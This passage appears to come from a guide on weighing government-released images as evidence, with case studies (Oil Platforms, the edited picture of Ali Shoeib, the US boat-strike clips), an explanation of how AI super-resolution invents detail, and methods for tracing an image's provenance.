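The rest of the evidence was little better. A Kuwaiti officer had seen a missile pass overhead but had not seen its launch or impact, and he gave his statement ten years later. The statement included the missile's bearing in the English version but not in the Arabic. The United States had recovered no fragments of the missile. Shipping organisations and a defence journal had blamed Iran at the time, but the Court did not know what their sources were. It repeated an earlier warning that many reports of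 a fact may come from a single source, in which case they are worth no more as evidence than that source.

Modern super-resolution would not have proved the American case, because even a sharp original image of launchers at Fao would not have shown that one of them fired this missile.

The United States attacked two more groups of platforms in April 1988, after a mine damaged the warship *Samuel B. Roberts*. In a letter to the Security Council, the United States said it had "conclusive evidence" that the mines in the area were recently made in Iran. The Court considered the matching serial numbers and found the evidence that Iran had laid the mine "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". These statements are compatible because the letter was about who made the mines, while the Court had to decide who laid the one that hit the ship, at a time when both Iran and Iraq were mining the Gulf.

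The United States also had to show that the platforms were legitimate targets. Its evidence of military activity at Reshadat did not sufficiently convince the judges, and it offered none for the platforms it attacked in 1988. The judges noted that it had repeatedly complained to Iran about mines but apparently never about the platforms. They refused to give it a "measure of discretion" in deciding whether its attacks were necessary. The Court found by fourteen votes to two that the attacks were not justified, but Iran won no compensation because the attacks had not breached the treaty's guarantee of free commerce.

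The judgment never specifies how strong the evidence had to be, which Judge Rosalyn Higgins criticised in a separate opinion. Bills, in a thesis on the Court's practice, contrasts the "conclusive" or "fully conclusive" proof it requires for grave allegations with its more flexible approach in other cases. Courts also rarely get to examine such evidence. The ICJ had jurisdiction only because of a 1955 treaty between the two countries, and it ruled sixteen years after the first attack. Journalists and legislators usually have to judge a picture much sooner, without the power to demand more evidence, but they can still place the burden of proof on the government and check whether separate reports share a source.

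### The two pictures of Ali Shoeib

On 28 March 2026, an Israeli strike hit a car near Jezzine in southern Lebanon and killed three media workers. Ali Shoeib (also spelled Shuaib or Shaib) was a veteran correspondent for Al Manar, the television channel of the Lebanese armed group and political party Hezbollah. Fatima Ftouni and her brother Mohammad, a cameraman, worked for Al Mayadeen, a channel sympathetic to Hezbollah.

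The Israeli military said that Shoeib belonged to the intelligence unit of the Radwan Force, Hezbollah's commandos. Long War Journal's *Israel kills Al Manar employee Ali Shuaib* (2026) details the allegation that he had cooperated with Hezbollah since 2013, formally joined its military apparatus in 2020, and passed photographs and information about Israeli positions to the Radwan Force.

The military then posted a split picture of him on X. One half showed him in a press vest and baseball cap, holding a microphone. The other half was a black-and-white version of the same photograph that showed him in a camouflage uniform and hat, according to Truthout. The caption read, "Turns out the 'press vest' was just a cover for terror." When Trey Yingst of Fox News asked where the uniformed picture came from, the military replied, "Unfortunately there isn't really a picture of it, it was Photoshopped",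 according to Mediaite's *IDF Released ‘Photoshopped’ Image of Journalist Wearing Military Clothes*.

On 29 March, a military spokesman, Lieutenant Colonel Nadav Shoshani, acknowledged that the picture had been edited. He posted a second, grainy picture of a man in fatigues standing by a tank, which he called "unedited", and identified the man as Shoeib. On 15 April the Foreign Press Association, which represents hundreds of journalists in Israel and the Palestinian territories, called the original picture "fake" and said the army should never have distributed it, regardless of any clarification, according to AFP's *Foreign media group slams Israel military over AI image* (2026).

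Nobody has publicly established whether AI made the uniform. The association criticised an "inappropriate use of artificial intelligence". AFP described the picture as AI-generated in one part of its story and photoshopped in another. The OECD's *Israeli Military Uses AI-Generated Image to Justify Killing Lebanese Journalist*, an entry in an incident database, states that the military "explicitly used AI", but the entry is machine-written and doesn't name a tool. The military's own word, "photoshopped", doesn't show whether AI was used, because Photoshop has included generative AI since 2023 and many people use the word for any edited picture. It is safest to describe the picture as a photograph altered with an unknown tool.

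Whether the uniform was added with AI or by hand would matter to someone counting cases of AI misuse, but it makes little difference to the picture's value as evidence. The military has admitted that the uniform was not in the original, so the picture is worthless as evidence that Shoeib ever wore one.

Long War Journal reports that another military spokesman, Avichay Adraee, released pictures of Shoeib in uniform, with the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, and with a Radwan commander. Several news organisations therefore went slightly too far in reporting that the military had provided no evidence. If those pictures are genuine, the military had real photographs of what it chose to fabricate. But it offered nothing to support the central allegation, that Shoeib passed intelligence to fighters. When AFP asked for evidence two days after the strike, the military replied, "No what we have is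 what we can state", according to L'Orient-Le Jour's *Israeli attack on journalists* (2026). The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ) also asked for evidence, and the military said only that it was still investigating the incident, according to CPJ's *Israeli strike on media car targets, kills 3 journalists in south Lebanon* (2026).

### What a uniform would prove

If the second photograph is genuine and shows Shoeib, it would prove that he once stood beside a tank in military clothing. Under IHL, journalists are civilians, and an attacker may target civilians only while they take a direct part in hostilities. An attacker may target fighters in an organised armed group at other times too. The Red Cross's 2009 guidance limits this category to people whose continuous function is to take part in combat. The United States and some other states define membership more broadly.

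Working for Hezbollah's television channel therefore does not by itself make someone a military target. A Human Rights Watch researcher told the *New York Times* that neither reporting on the advance of Israeli troops nor spreading propaganda does so, in a passage reproduced by the blog Elder of Ziyon (2026). Janina Dill, an Oxford professor quoted by the Columbia Journalism Review, argues that no journalism, however biased, counts as taking a direct part in hostilities.

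The contrary argument starts from Hezbollah's own statements. Its leaders have long denied having separate military and political wings, and Long War Journal quotes Al Manar managers describing the channel as a weapon. After Shoeib's death, a Hezbollah newspaper called him "a partner in creating victory". These statements make it hard to describe him as a neutral reporter. But if belonging to an undivided organisation made someone a lawful target, Israel could also target Hezbollah's members of parliament and schoolteachers, which few lawyers would accept.

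Under the Red Cross guidance, passing on troop positions so that fighters can attack them is direct participation in hostilities, and someone who did it continuously for a military unit could lose civilian protection for as long as the role lasted. Shoeib openly photographed Israeli soldiers and published the pictures, but it is disputed whether he also sent information privately to the Radwan Force. A picture of his clothes cannot help settle that, though messages, phone records or captured documents could.

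The uniform may still be weak evidence of membership, depending on how often reporters in his position wore one. Beeri and Peri write in *Ali Shoeib*, published by the Israeli research centre Alma, that he covered the Syrian civil war with close access to Hezbollah's forces and was photographed there in its uniform. They present this as part of the case against him, but his reporting there could also be an innocent explanation for such a picture. Suppose, using invented figures, that other information puts the chance that a man is an operative at 20%, and that 60% of operatives have been photographed in fatigues. The photograph raises that chance to 33% if 30% of war reporters embedded with the group have also been photographed in fatigues, and to 83% if only 3% have. Nobody has published the real figures, and the photograph's date and place would matter as much as the clothes.

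Beeri and Peri also note that Hezbollah fighters have avoided wearing uniforms on operations in recent years to stay inconspicuous. A man in a baseball cap could therefore be an operative, and the lack of a picture of Shoeib in uniform would not have cleared him. The uniform in the forged half of the split picture would not have decided his legal status either.

Their better evidence is two indictments, not photographs. A 2006 Israeli indictment accused a resident of the border village of Ghajar of giving military information to Shoeib, who allegedly put him in touch with a Hezbollah handler. A 2019 indictment accused an Israeli citizen of contacting Shoeib to offer help. Indictments are only accusations, and neither shows what Shoeib was doing in March 2026, but both are specific and predate the strike by years. The claim that he joined the military wing in 2020 is harder to assess. Alma,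 Long War Journal and several news reports repeat it, but Alma lists a military spokesman's post among its sources, and the news reports attribute the claim to the military. The ICJ's warning about single sources therefore applies to this claim.

None of the pictures concerns the other people in the car. The military later called Mohammad Ftouni a member of Hezbollah's military wing, again without evidence, and said it was aware of reports that a female journalist had died. Even if Shoeib was a lawful target, the attackers had to weigh the expected harm to any civilian travelling with him.

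Israel made many more such allegations in October 2026. The IDF's *The Press Files* names 170 media workers killed in Gaza and calls them military operatives, citing open sources, captured documents and interrogations. Shehada (2026), in *Debunking Israel's latest list of 'terrorist' journalists in Gaza*, found that 59 of the 170 entries gave no evidence. Another entry rested on one photograph of a man making a victory sign near the Gaza fence on 7 October.

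Some of the allegations are much better supported. The Jewish Chronicle's *When Gaza’s ‘dead journalists’ turn out to be terrorists* (2026) reports that Palestinian Islamic Jihad listed Tarek Skheil as a commander killed in action, although CPJ had listed him as a media worker. An armed group may have its own reasons to claim a dead man as a member, but its notice is still stronger evidence than a picture of him in uniform. A reader has to judge each file separately, because Skheil's case and the 59 empty entries are weak evidence about anyone else on the list.

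### The boat-strike clips

On 2 September 2025, US forces attacked a speedboat in the Caribbean and killed 11 people. The same day, President Trump posted about half a minute of aerial footage showing the boat moving and then exploding. Over the following months, the administration published similar clips of further strikes on boats that it said were carrying drugs.

Venezuela's communications minister, Freddy Ñáñez, said that the first video was probably AI-generated. His evidence was an answer from Google's chatbot Gemini, which had described the explosion as almost cartoonish. Reuters examined the footage, partly with manipulation-detection software, and found no sign of tampering, though it said its checks were continuing. Later events left little doubt. US officials discussed the attack in detail, and legislators watched longer footage of it. Venezuela's position also changed, and by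 mid-October its UN ambassador was accusing Washington of killing at least 27 people in the strikes, according to *Venezuela asks UN Security Council to say US strikes illegal*, a Reuters report carried in The Annapurna Express.

The footage was apparently genuine, but it showed very little of what the United States needed to prove. McBrien (2025), in *Trump Offers First Legal Justification for Venezuela Boat Strike*, reports that the administration told Congress two days later that it had acted in self-defence. TRT World reports that it later told the Security Council the strikes were consistent with Article 51. Under the ICJ's reasoning, it would have to show an armed attack on the United States. A clear video of cocaine on the deck would be good evidence of smuggling, but most states treat smuggling as a crime and respond to it with arrests. The administration argued that the cartels are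 "non-State terrorist" groups that kill thousands of Americans, according to the United Nations' *Venezuela Calls Caribbean Vessel Attacks ‘Extrajudicial Killings’*. Whether that amounts to an armed attack is a legal question that footage of a boat cannot settle.

The clips did not establish who the people on board were. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said after the first strike that "we knew exactly who was in that boat". The ACLU (2025), in a request for a hearing before the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, cites an October report by the Intercept that the administration had admitted not knowing exactly whom the strikes were killing. The report quoted Representative Sara Jacobs. These statements do not quite contradict each other, because officials might know that a crew works for a smuggling group without knowing anyone's name. A viewer could not check either statement from a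 video of small figures on a boat.

Independent evidence from outside the published clips supports part of the American account. In September 2025, the Dominican Republic said it had recovered 377 packages of cocaine from a speedboat that US forces had destroyed. The Associated Press later investigated several of the Venezuelan dead in their home villages and found that they had been running drugs, although most were labourers and low-level smugglers rather than gang leaders.

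The government cut the most important events from the first video. In late November, the *Washington Post* reported that two men had survived the first explosion and that US forces had then killed them in a second attack. IHL prohibits attacks on people who are shipwrecked and no longer fighting, so the clip, which ended before the second attack, omitted a possible war crime. Reporters also learned that the boat had turned around before the strike, apparently after the crew saw an aircraft, and that it may have been heading to meet a ship bound for Suriname. Those details weaken the claim that the boat was an immediate threat to the United States.

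Legislators who watched the longer footage in December still disagreed. Representative Jim Himes described two people in clear distress with no means of moving. Senator Tom Cotton thought they were trying to right a boat loaded with drugs and stay in the fight. Releasing a full recording doesn't guarantee agreement, but both men based their views on the relevant minutes. Hegseth refused to release that footage to the public, although Congress passed a law that month demanding the unedited video for its own committees.

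### Two cases from before generative AI

Governments were publishing pictures that were weak evidence long before AI could make them. On 5 February 2003, the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, showed the Security Council satellite images of a munitions site at Taji, Iraq. He said they showed bunkers holding chemical weapons, with a decontamination truck beside one of them. A later image of the site showed the truck gone as UN inspectors arrived. On 14 February, the chief inspector, Hans Blix, pointed out that the two images were taken several weeks apart and that the movement could easily have been routine.

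The images were authentic, but analysts had mislabeled them, treating an ambiguous type of tanker truck as a sign of chemical weapons. A presidential commission found in 2005 that they had also mistaken more frequent satellite coverage for more frequent activity at suspected chemical weapons sites. After the invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles. An AI model trained on those analysts' labels would have mislabeled the truck in the same way, but more quickly.

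In November 2017, Russia's defence ministry posted pictures it called irrefutable proof that the United States was protecting Islamic State fighters leaving the Syrian town of Abu Kamal. Within hours, online investigators showed that one picture was a still from a mobile game, *AC-130 Gunship Simulator*. Others came from Iraqi air force footage filmed in 2016. The ministry blamed a civilian employee, removed the pictures and posted new ones to support the same allegation.

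Exposing the game did not prove the allegation false, but the ministry's only remaining evidence was whatever the replacements contained. Shoshani's second photograph of Shoeib is in the same position. A publisher who has just withdrawn a false picture deserves less trust when it offers another, so a careful reader would want the original file, its date and the photographer's name.

### Working through a published picture

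An investigator can begin by writing down exactly what the government claims, in a sentence that could be proved false. "He was sending troop positions to the Radwan Force in March 2026" is specific enough to test, while "He was a terrorist" is too vague. Official statements often combine several claims. The American letter about the mines, for example, covered both where they were made and what Iran had intended them to do.

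It then helps to assume the picture is genuine and ask how much of that sentence it would establish. The boat clips would show that a boat exploded, and Powell's images would show that a truck was parked near a bunker.

Governments also publish pictures they don't intend as evidence. In September 2024, Israel's foreign minister, Israel Katz, accused Hezbollah of keeping missiles in Lebanese homes and attached a picture of its leader, Hassan Nasrallah. EBU Spotlight's *Israeli Foreign Minister posted doctored image of Hezbollah chief featuring AI-generated material* found that someone had placed a photograph of Nasrallah's head on an AI-generated scene. Katz might reasonably reply that he was illustrating an argument, as a cartoonist does. The Israeli military could not plausibly say the same of the split picture of Shoeib, because the caption presented the vest as a cover for the uniform.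 A government that wants to illustrate a claim can write "illustration" on the picture itself, where the label is more likely to survive reposting than one in the caption.

Cuts are harder to detect than alterations because every remaining frame may be authentic. The investigator can ask when the full recording starts and ends, whether other aircraft or cameras filmed the same event, and why the clip stops where it does. A clip that covers only the few seconds before impact would not show what the crew saw before deciding to fire, or whether anyone survived. A government may have good reasons to withhold the full footage, but disclosing its length would rarely expose a secret.

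When the attackers obtained the picture matters differently under each body of law. Whether an armed attack took place is a question of fact, and a state may prove it with material it finds later. In *Oil Platforms*, the United States relied partly on documents its forces seized from a Reshadat platform while attacking it, and the ICJ considered them with the other evidence. Under IHL, by contrast, such documents could not justify the choice of target, because no commander could have relied on them when choosing it. Shoshani posted his photograph of Shoeib the day after the strike, and the military has not said whether the officers who approved the attack had seen it.

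## Finding out what enhancement added to an image

Anyone can now use an AI enhancer to sharpen a grainy photograph, such as the second picture that the Israeli military said showed Ali Shoeib, but the resulting face may not resemble the person photographed. The enhancer works only from the recorded pixels and the patterns it learned in training, so judging its output starts with what the camera recorded.

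### How a sensor loses detail

A camera turns a scene into numbers in three steps. The lens, the air and any movement spread the light from each point over the points around it. The sensor then divides this blurred scene into squares and records one brightness value for each. Finally, random disturbances in the electronics and the light shift every value slightly. Engineers write this as:

y = D(Bx) + n

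Here x is the scene in fine detail, B is the blur, D is the sampling that reduces many fine values to one per pixel, n is the noise, and y is the recorded image. *SuperF* (2025) imitates images from Sentinel-2, a pair of European satellites whose images are free, by blurring sharp satellite images (B) and then replacing each square block of pixels with the block's average (D).

Super-resolution tries to work backwards from the recorded image y to the scene x. Sentinel-2's sharpest pixels are 10 metres wide, so enlarging the image to 2.5-metre pixels yields 4 × 4 = 16 output pixels for each one recorded. If the recorded value is roughly the average of those 16, the enhancer has one equation with 16 unknowns in each colour band. Neighbouring pixels help a little because blur carries light across their borders, but a vast number of different scenes would still have produced the same recorded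 image. Noise adds more possible scenes, because nobody can tell apart two scenes whose recorded images differ by less than the noise.

Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, tested which details of a sharp image can be recovered from a coarse version of it. They altered the sharp image so that buildings in good condition no longer appeared to be, and the change almost vanished in the coarse version. No method could therefore determine the buildings' condition from the coarse image alone. But a whole group of houses left a clear trace, which any method consistent with the coarse image would have to reproduce. Someone assessing a strike from an image enlarged in this way might reasonably conclude that a row of houses was there, but not that a bomb had damaged it.

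### One vehicle in one pixel

A vehicle measuring 5 by 2 metres covers 10 square metres, a tenth of one original pixel. Suppose the ground has a brightness of 100 and the vehicle 200, in invented units. Ignoring blur and noise, the pixel records 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 200 = 110. It would record the same value for a pale patch of 20 square metres with a brightness of 150, or for bare ground that was 10% brighter.

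Even in a real 2.5-metre image, this vehicle would fill only four-fifths of each of two pixels if it lined up with the grid. Those two pixels could lie in 24 places within the block of 16, and the block's average would be 110 in every case. If an enhancer draws the vehicle in one of these places, both its position and the direction it faces are guesses.

If the surrounding pixels read 100 and the noise is only a unit or two, an analyst can infer that something in that square was brighter than the ground around it. If the same pixel read 100 the day before, in similar light, something probably changed. The analyst can't infer that the object was a vehicle, let alone a missile launcher. An empty-looking square also doesn't show that nothing was there, because a vehicle with a brightness of 110 would raise the reading only to 101, which the noise could hide.

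*Beyond Visual Fidelity* (Li, Chai and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on dead trees with crowns 5 to 10 metres across. A mapping program trained on 1,600 images and tested on 400 found almost nothing in the original Sentinel-2 images, and enhancement improved its score by 4% at most. The smallest crowns cover about 20 square metres, twice the area of the vehicle.

### How a network picks an answer

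Training adjusts a super-resolution network until its output for each coarse image resembles the sharp image paired with it, usually of the same place. Given a new image, the network produces the kind of detail that usually accompanied similar pixels in training. It may draw a car where there is a water tank if bright dots on tarmac were usually cars in the training images, or smooth away a real shed if sheds were rare in similar fields.

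Better training helps only up to a point. Iagaru and colleagues shrank images of handwritten digits and trained networks to restore them, leaving every 1, 3 and 4 out of the training set. Without noise, the network restored the first 100 test images almost perfectly, including the 1s, 3s and 4s. Networks trained with noise made more mistakes as the noise increased, and one turned a 4 into a 9. The noise had hidden the small differences between digits. Iagaru and colleagues also proved that any method will invent some small details if its answers fit the recorded image and fall within a narrow enough range.

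### Which kinds of processing carry more risk

Cropping and adjusting contrast carry the least risk because they use only the recorded pixels and cannot add objects from another photograph. They can still mislead, as a crop could if it cut the playground out of a picture of a school. SWGDE's *Image Processing Guidelines*, from a US working group on digital evidence, warn that too much contrast destroys detail in the lightest and darkest areas, and that heavy sharpening makes noise more visible. But anyone who has the original can see what changed.

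Combining several real exposures is riskier, but it can recover real detail. If the camera shifts by a fraction of a pixel between exposures, each new frame measures the scene on a slightly different grid and adds new equations. In principle, 16 suitably shifted frames could supply one equation for each unknown in the example above, although blur and noise reduce the benefit.

Combining images works best when nothing moves between them. Sentinel-2 returns to a place about every five days, so combining eight passes may sharpen a warehouse but blur or erase a truck that was there for only one of them. Drone video suits vehicles better because its frames are fractions of a second apart.

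AI enhancement of a single image is the riskiest of these methods because any detail not in the recording has to come from the network's training. Retnanto, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pretty Pictures*, compared single-image and multi-image enhancement on Sentinel-2 images of Hanoi. The single-image network had a hallucination score of 0.299, against 0.270 for a network that combined eight images. Plain enlargement, which invents nothing, scored 0.236, so the single-image network was nearly twice as far above that baseline as the eight-image network.

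The two kinds of method can overlap. Retnanto and colleagues' system combines eight exposures and then adds learned detail, so an image captioned "made from several images" may still contain invented detail.

### Why a sharper image can be less accurate

A network could avoid choosing among the vehicle's 24 possible places by giving all 16 output pixels a value of 110, which would produce a faint smudge. A generative network would instead draw a crisp vehicle in one place. If that place didn't overlap the right one, four pixels would be wrong by 80 units each, for a mean squared error of 1,600. The smudge would look worse but be more accurate by this measure, with an error of 700.

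Mühlhaus, Jangir and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Super-Resolution Models for Real-World Sentinel-2 Applications*, found this pattern in real images. They compared four networks that halved the pixel size from 20 to 10 metres. One was a diffusion model, which builds up an image by removing noise step by step. Its images looked sharpest and scored best for naturalness, but they had added texture in uniform areas. On a standard measure of closeness to the true image, the diffusion model scored 34.1 decibels, against 38.0 for the best network, which means its squared error was about two and a half times as large.

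Enhancement can also add detail to photographs of people. Some media outlets published a sharpened picture of the US pilot in Kuwait that showed four fingers on each hand. Gkogkou and Fitzpatrick report that the earlier, blurry copy had none of the detail in the pilot's face, so the enhancer had added that too. If the model had drawn five fingers, the face would have been just as much of a guess, but there would have been no obvious clue.

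The processing changed the size of the fire in the Erbil picture, the detail a viewer would most want to know. Evangelos Kanoulas, an AI professor at the University of Amsterdam, told AFP that enhancement could similarly make a crowd look larger or a protest more violent. He said the result can look "more 'real' than the original".

Making a face clearer can also make identification less accurate. NIST's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence tools for Image Processing for Facial Recognition* (2026) describes a security-camera image that a facial recognition system matched to the right person's mugshot, though with a low score. After AI enhancement, which changed the shape of the mouth, the right person no longer appeared among the candidates. The document calls what such tools add "artificial pixel information".

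### How much detail models invent and miss

*A Comprehensive Benchmark for Optical Remote Sensing Image Super-Resolution* (Aybar, Montero and colleagues, 2024) introduces OpenSR-test, which measures both invented and omitted detail. The test uses Sentinel-2 images paired with sharper images of the same places from the same day, with each pair aligned and matched in colour. It compares the enhanced version of a Sentinel-2 image with the sharper image and with a plain enlargement of the original. Where the enhanced image resembles the sharper one, the test counts an improvement. Where it resembles the plain enlargement, the enhancer has omitted real detail, and where it resembles neither, the enhancer has invented something.

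ESA OpenSR's *opensr-test*, the software that runs the test, includes newer results for five models. The table gives the share of image patches in each category, based on a measure of how similar two pictures look.

| Model | Invented | Omitted | Improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| satlas | 60% | 6% | 34% |
| ldm_baseline | 46% | 36% | 19% |
| sr4rs | 34% | 19% | 47% |
| opensrmodel | 6% | 67% | 27% |
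| superimage | 4% | 88% | 8% |

The models that add the least false detail also leave out the most real detail. An analyst using superimage would see few false objects but gain little from the enhancement, while satlas adds a lot of detail, most of it wrong.

These percentages cover all invented detail, not just false buildings or vehicles, so a patch of grass with the wrong texture counts as much as a patch with a nonexistent truck. They also depend heavily on how the test measures similarity. When it compares brightness pixel by pixel, the invented share for sr4rs rises from 34% to 73%, although satlas still has the highest share and superimage the lowest. The datasets contain only 178 images in total, and some of the "sharp" reference images were blurrier than expected, which inflated the invented share for every model.

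Other experiments test whether a program can perform a useful task with the enhanced image. Li and colleagues assembled images from about 36,000 locations and tested nine enhancers in 270 combinations of models and tasks. In the harder half of the study, which covered buildings, the enhancers had to turn each 10-metre pixel into about 278 pixels of 0.6 metres. The researchers scored building maps with F1, which penalises both missed and false buildings and reaches 1 for a perfect map. The best score was 0.82 with real sharp images, 0.51 with enhanced images and 0.50 with the original coarse images, so the best mapping program gained almost nothing from enhancement. A weaker program improved much more, from 0.12 to 0.46.

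The results from Hanoi look far better. Retnanto and colleagues' program classified land cover correctly for 44.0% of pixels in plainly enlarged images, 74.6% in enhanced images and 85.6% in real sharp ones. But they had trained it only on sharp images, so it was bound to do worse on blurry ones, whereas Li and colleagues trained their programs separately on each kind of image. Some of the gain in Hanoi therefore probably came from making the images look more like the training images, rather than from recovering what was on the ground.

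Enhancement works best on features that cover a large area. *InfScene-SR* (2026) reports that a program mapping iceplant, a spreading ground cover, scored 0.755 on enhanced images and 0.758 on real ones, where 1 would be perfect overlap with the true map. Results for patches of vegetation are weak evidence of how well enhancement works on single vehicles. *SpatialSR* (2026) found that generative methods produced more invented detail and distorted shapes at higher enlargement.

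An enhancer processes before-and-after pictures of a strike separately and may fill in the same undamaged roof differently in each, so a viewer may see damage where nothing changed. *Super-resolution as Spatial Downscaling* (2026) measures this artificial change by enhancing repeated images of an unchanged scene. An investigator could do the same with two images from before the strike. If the enhanced versions differ as much as the before-and-after pair does, the apparent damage is poor evidence.

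*VHA* (Ryou, Ha and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for invented detail. A model that understands both images and text writes questions about an enhanced image and a true sharp image, then answers them using each. Different answers reveal missing or unsupported details. Like most of these tests, the method needs the true image, which an investigator of a strike rarely has. Investigators can use it to judge how far to trust a tool in general, but not whether the launcher in a particular picture is real.

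### When enhancement is worth using

Sharp satellite images are expensive, and suppliers typically require an order of at least 25 to 50 square kilometres, according to Faliq. A human rights group that wants to watch 200 villages for burning or mass displacement may not be able to afford them every week. Sentinel-2 images of all 200 are free, and enhancing them may help a small team decide which three villages to examine in a sharper image. If enhancement added a false detail, the group wastes the price of an image, but an officer who relies on such a detail to choose a target could kill people.

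Enhancers may be least reliable where people need them most. Faliq notes that satellites often photograph oil installations and some cities in northern Libya but rarely cover rural South Sudan, so training data may contain few places like rural South Sudan. A model that has learned mostly from cities may draw straight streets through a settlement of huts or miss a mass grave. Before relying on an enhancer in a new region, a monitoring group should test it on a few nearby places where the group already has sharp images.

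### Handling an enhanced image

Finding out what enhancement added to an image starts with the original file. SWGDE's guidelines require examiners to preserve it, work on a copy, and document each step well enough for someone with similar training to follow. The original should be the file from the sensor if possible, because a copy from social media has usually lost detail to compression. SWGDE says that nobody can replace information that has been totally lost.

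For AI tools, the record should include the model and its version, the settings, the order of steps, any text prompt, and the random seed (the number that fixes the model's random choices) if the software shows it. Criminal Legal News' *When AI Invents the Pixels* points out that the same tool can produce different results from the same video. A Washington State court excluded an AI-enhanced video in State v. Puloka partly because of concerns about reproducibility, according to Expert Witness Profiler's *Washington Court Rules Against Admitting AI-Enhanced Video as Evidence*.

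The investigator should then run the tool several times and try other methods, including plain enlargement. If an object appears in one run but not the next, the recording contains little evidence of it. Agreement between results is weaker evidence than it seems, because models trained on similar images may make the same error.

Another useful check is to shrink the enhanced image back to its original size and compare it with the recorded image. If the two don't match, the enhanced image is inconsistent with the data it was made from. A match proves much less, since all 24 positions of the vehicle would pass. ESA built a related safeguard into its OpenSR models that keeps the broad patterns in the output consistent with the recorded image, but no such constraint can catch invented detail that disappears when the image is shrunk.

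Iagaru and colleagues' work suggests a more thorough version of this check for a disputed object. The investigator edits the object out of a copy of the enhanced image, fills the gap with plausible ground, and shrinks the copy using the sensor's blur and sampling. If the shrunken copy still matches the recording to within the noise, the recording can't show whether the object was there. In the example above, erasing the vehicle would lower the pixel from 110 to 100, so the check would support the presence of something bright, but not that it was a vehicle, because replacing the vehicle with the pale patch would leave the pixel at 110. The method needs a good estimate of the blur and sampling, which is much harder to get for a photograph that has passed through several phones than for an image from a known satellite.

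Anyone who publishes an enhanced image should put the original beside it at the same scale and mark on the picture itself which details are estimates added by the enhancement.

Added detail is best treated as a lead. A shape like a launcher in an enhanced image is a good reason to order a sharper satellite image, send a drone or ask a witness. NIST advises examiners to use the unedited image when deciding whether two faces match, and the same rule makes sense for launchers. If no better image arrives before the strike decision, the officer still knows only what the original shows.

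## Tracing where an image came from

Investigators need the original file to check what an enhancer added, but a picture of a strike usually reaches them as a copy of a copy. They have to work backwards from that copy to reconstruct the picture's provenance, including who or what made it and every later change.

### The earliest copy and its maker

Reverse image search tools, such as Google Lens and TinEye, compare an uploaded picture with the ones they have indexed. The investigator looks for the oldest result and for any version that is larger or less cropped. An earlier copy revealed that the photograph of the US pilot in Kuwait had been sharpened. If a picture said to show a strike was online before the strike happened, the investigator can stop checking.

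The oldest result is only the oldest copy the tool has indexed, and many strike pictures first appear in private messaging groups. Timestamps can also mislead, because platforms often show them in the viewer's own time zone. A picture posted in Minab at 11:00 on the day of the school strike would appear in New York as posted at 2:30 that morning, seemingly hours before the missiles hit.

The first person to post a picture may not have taken it. An investigator can ask where the photographer stood and what happened next, and request the frames taken just before and after. Someone who was there usually has several frames, whereas a forger would have to invent a consistent set. But a refusal to answer is not a sign of forgery, because the person may fear arrest. *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, reports that Gulf governments detained dozens of people while trying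 to suppress images of Iranian drone attacks.

### The original file and its metadata

To get the camera's original file, the investigator should ask the photographer to copy it from the memory card or send it as a document. Messaging apps usually leave documents uncompressed.

Metadata is the information stored in a file alongside the pixels. For a phone photograph, it can include the time, the device, the editing software and the coordinates. A satellite file normally gives the satellite's name, the time, the viewing angle and the height of the sun. These details can expose careless mistakes. For example, Sentinel-2 satellites pass over at about 10:30 a.m. local solar time, so a Sentinel-2 credit on a picture with long evening shadows is wrong.

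Metadata is more useful for revealing problems with an image than for authenticating it. Free software can rewrite any field, and a camera's clock may be wrong. Most social media platforms remove much of the metadata, so its absence from a downloaded copy proves nothing.

### The satellite operator's archive

Commercial operators catalogue each image by place and time, usually with an identifying number. An investigator who finds the matching entry can obtain the operator's version and overlay the two images. Clouds, shadows and parked vehicles should all match, and anything that appears in only one image needs explaining. If the catalogue has no matching entry, the image's credit to the operator may be false, or the operator may not have released the image.

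An archive can also help when the disputed picture came from someone else. Planet Labs, which has more than 200 satellites, can photograph most of the Earth's land once a day, so its images from the day before and the day after a strike may show whether the damage is real.

The *Washington Post* made this kind of comparison in May 2026, after Iranian media published satellite pictures of damaged US bases. Its reporters located 128 of the pictures and checked 109 against Sentinel-2 images, according to *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026). They also laid the Iranian pictures over the latest high-resolution Planet images they could get. The pictures appeared genuine, and the reporters counted 217 damaged structures and 11 damaged pieces of equipment at 15 sites. With 10-metre pixels, Sentinel-2 can confirm that a warehouse burned down but not that a radar dish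 is bent. Evan Hill, one of the reporters, told CJR that recent Planet images would have let them be more precise and fully confident that the Iranian pictures were legitimate.

None of this works for pictures from a military drone or spy satellite, because only the government that owns it has the archive.

### What a hash proves

A hash function turns a file of any size into a number of fixed length. SHA-256, the usual choice, gives a value of 64 characters. The value for the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the value for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible values, about 10⁷⁷, and nobody has found two different files with the same value.

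Matching hashes show that two files are identical. An investigator should record a new file's hash before doing anything else with it. If a court computes the same hash two years later, it has the same file. The investigator should also send the hash to someone outside the office, because a person who could replace both the file and the recorded hash could pass off a different file as the original.

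A hash is no evidence of what happened to a file before the hash was computed, so a forged image will still match its hash if nobody has altered it since. Different hashes are also weak evidence of tampering, because resaving a photograph or sending it through a messaging app changes the file even if the picture looks the same. Investigators can find such copies with a perceptual hash, which changes little when the picture changes little. For the same reason, a perceptual hash may not reveal that someone has added a small launcher.

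### How Content Credentials work

Content Credentials attach a signed provenance record to a media file. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and other organisations set up in 2021.

Suppose a photographer uses a camera that supports the standard to take a picture of a truck. The camera computes a hash of the image and adds details such as the time and the camera model. It then signs this record with a private key, a secret number stored in the camera. Only someone with the private key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. A certificate from a recognised issuer links the public key to the signer.

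The photographer next crops and brightens the picture in software that also supports the standard. The software creates a second record, which lists both edits, contains a hash of the new version and refers to the camera's record. If a picture editor then sharpens the truck with a supporting AI tool, a third record should list that step. A reader with a checking tool can go through the whole sequence. If someone later paints in a launcher with software that doesn't support the standard, the pixels will no longer match the last signed hash, and the check will fail.

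A forger can easily get around this by removing the record altogether. Kaptur, a blog about the photography business, points out that screenshots don't carry the record and many platforms strip it from uploads. Most existing photographs never had one. A missing credential therefore proves nothing, and Kaptur warns that trusting only pictures with credentials would mean discarding most of the historical record.

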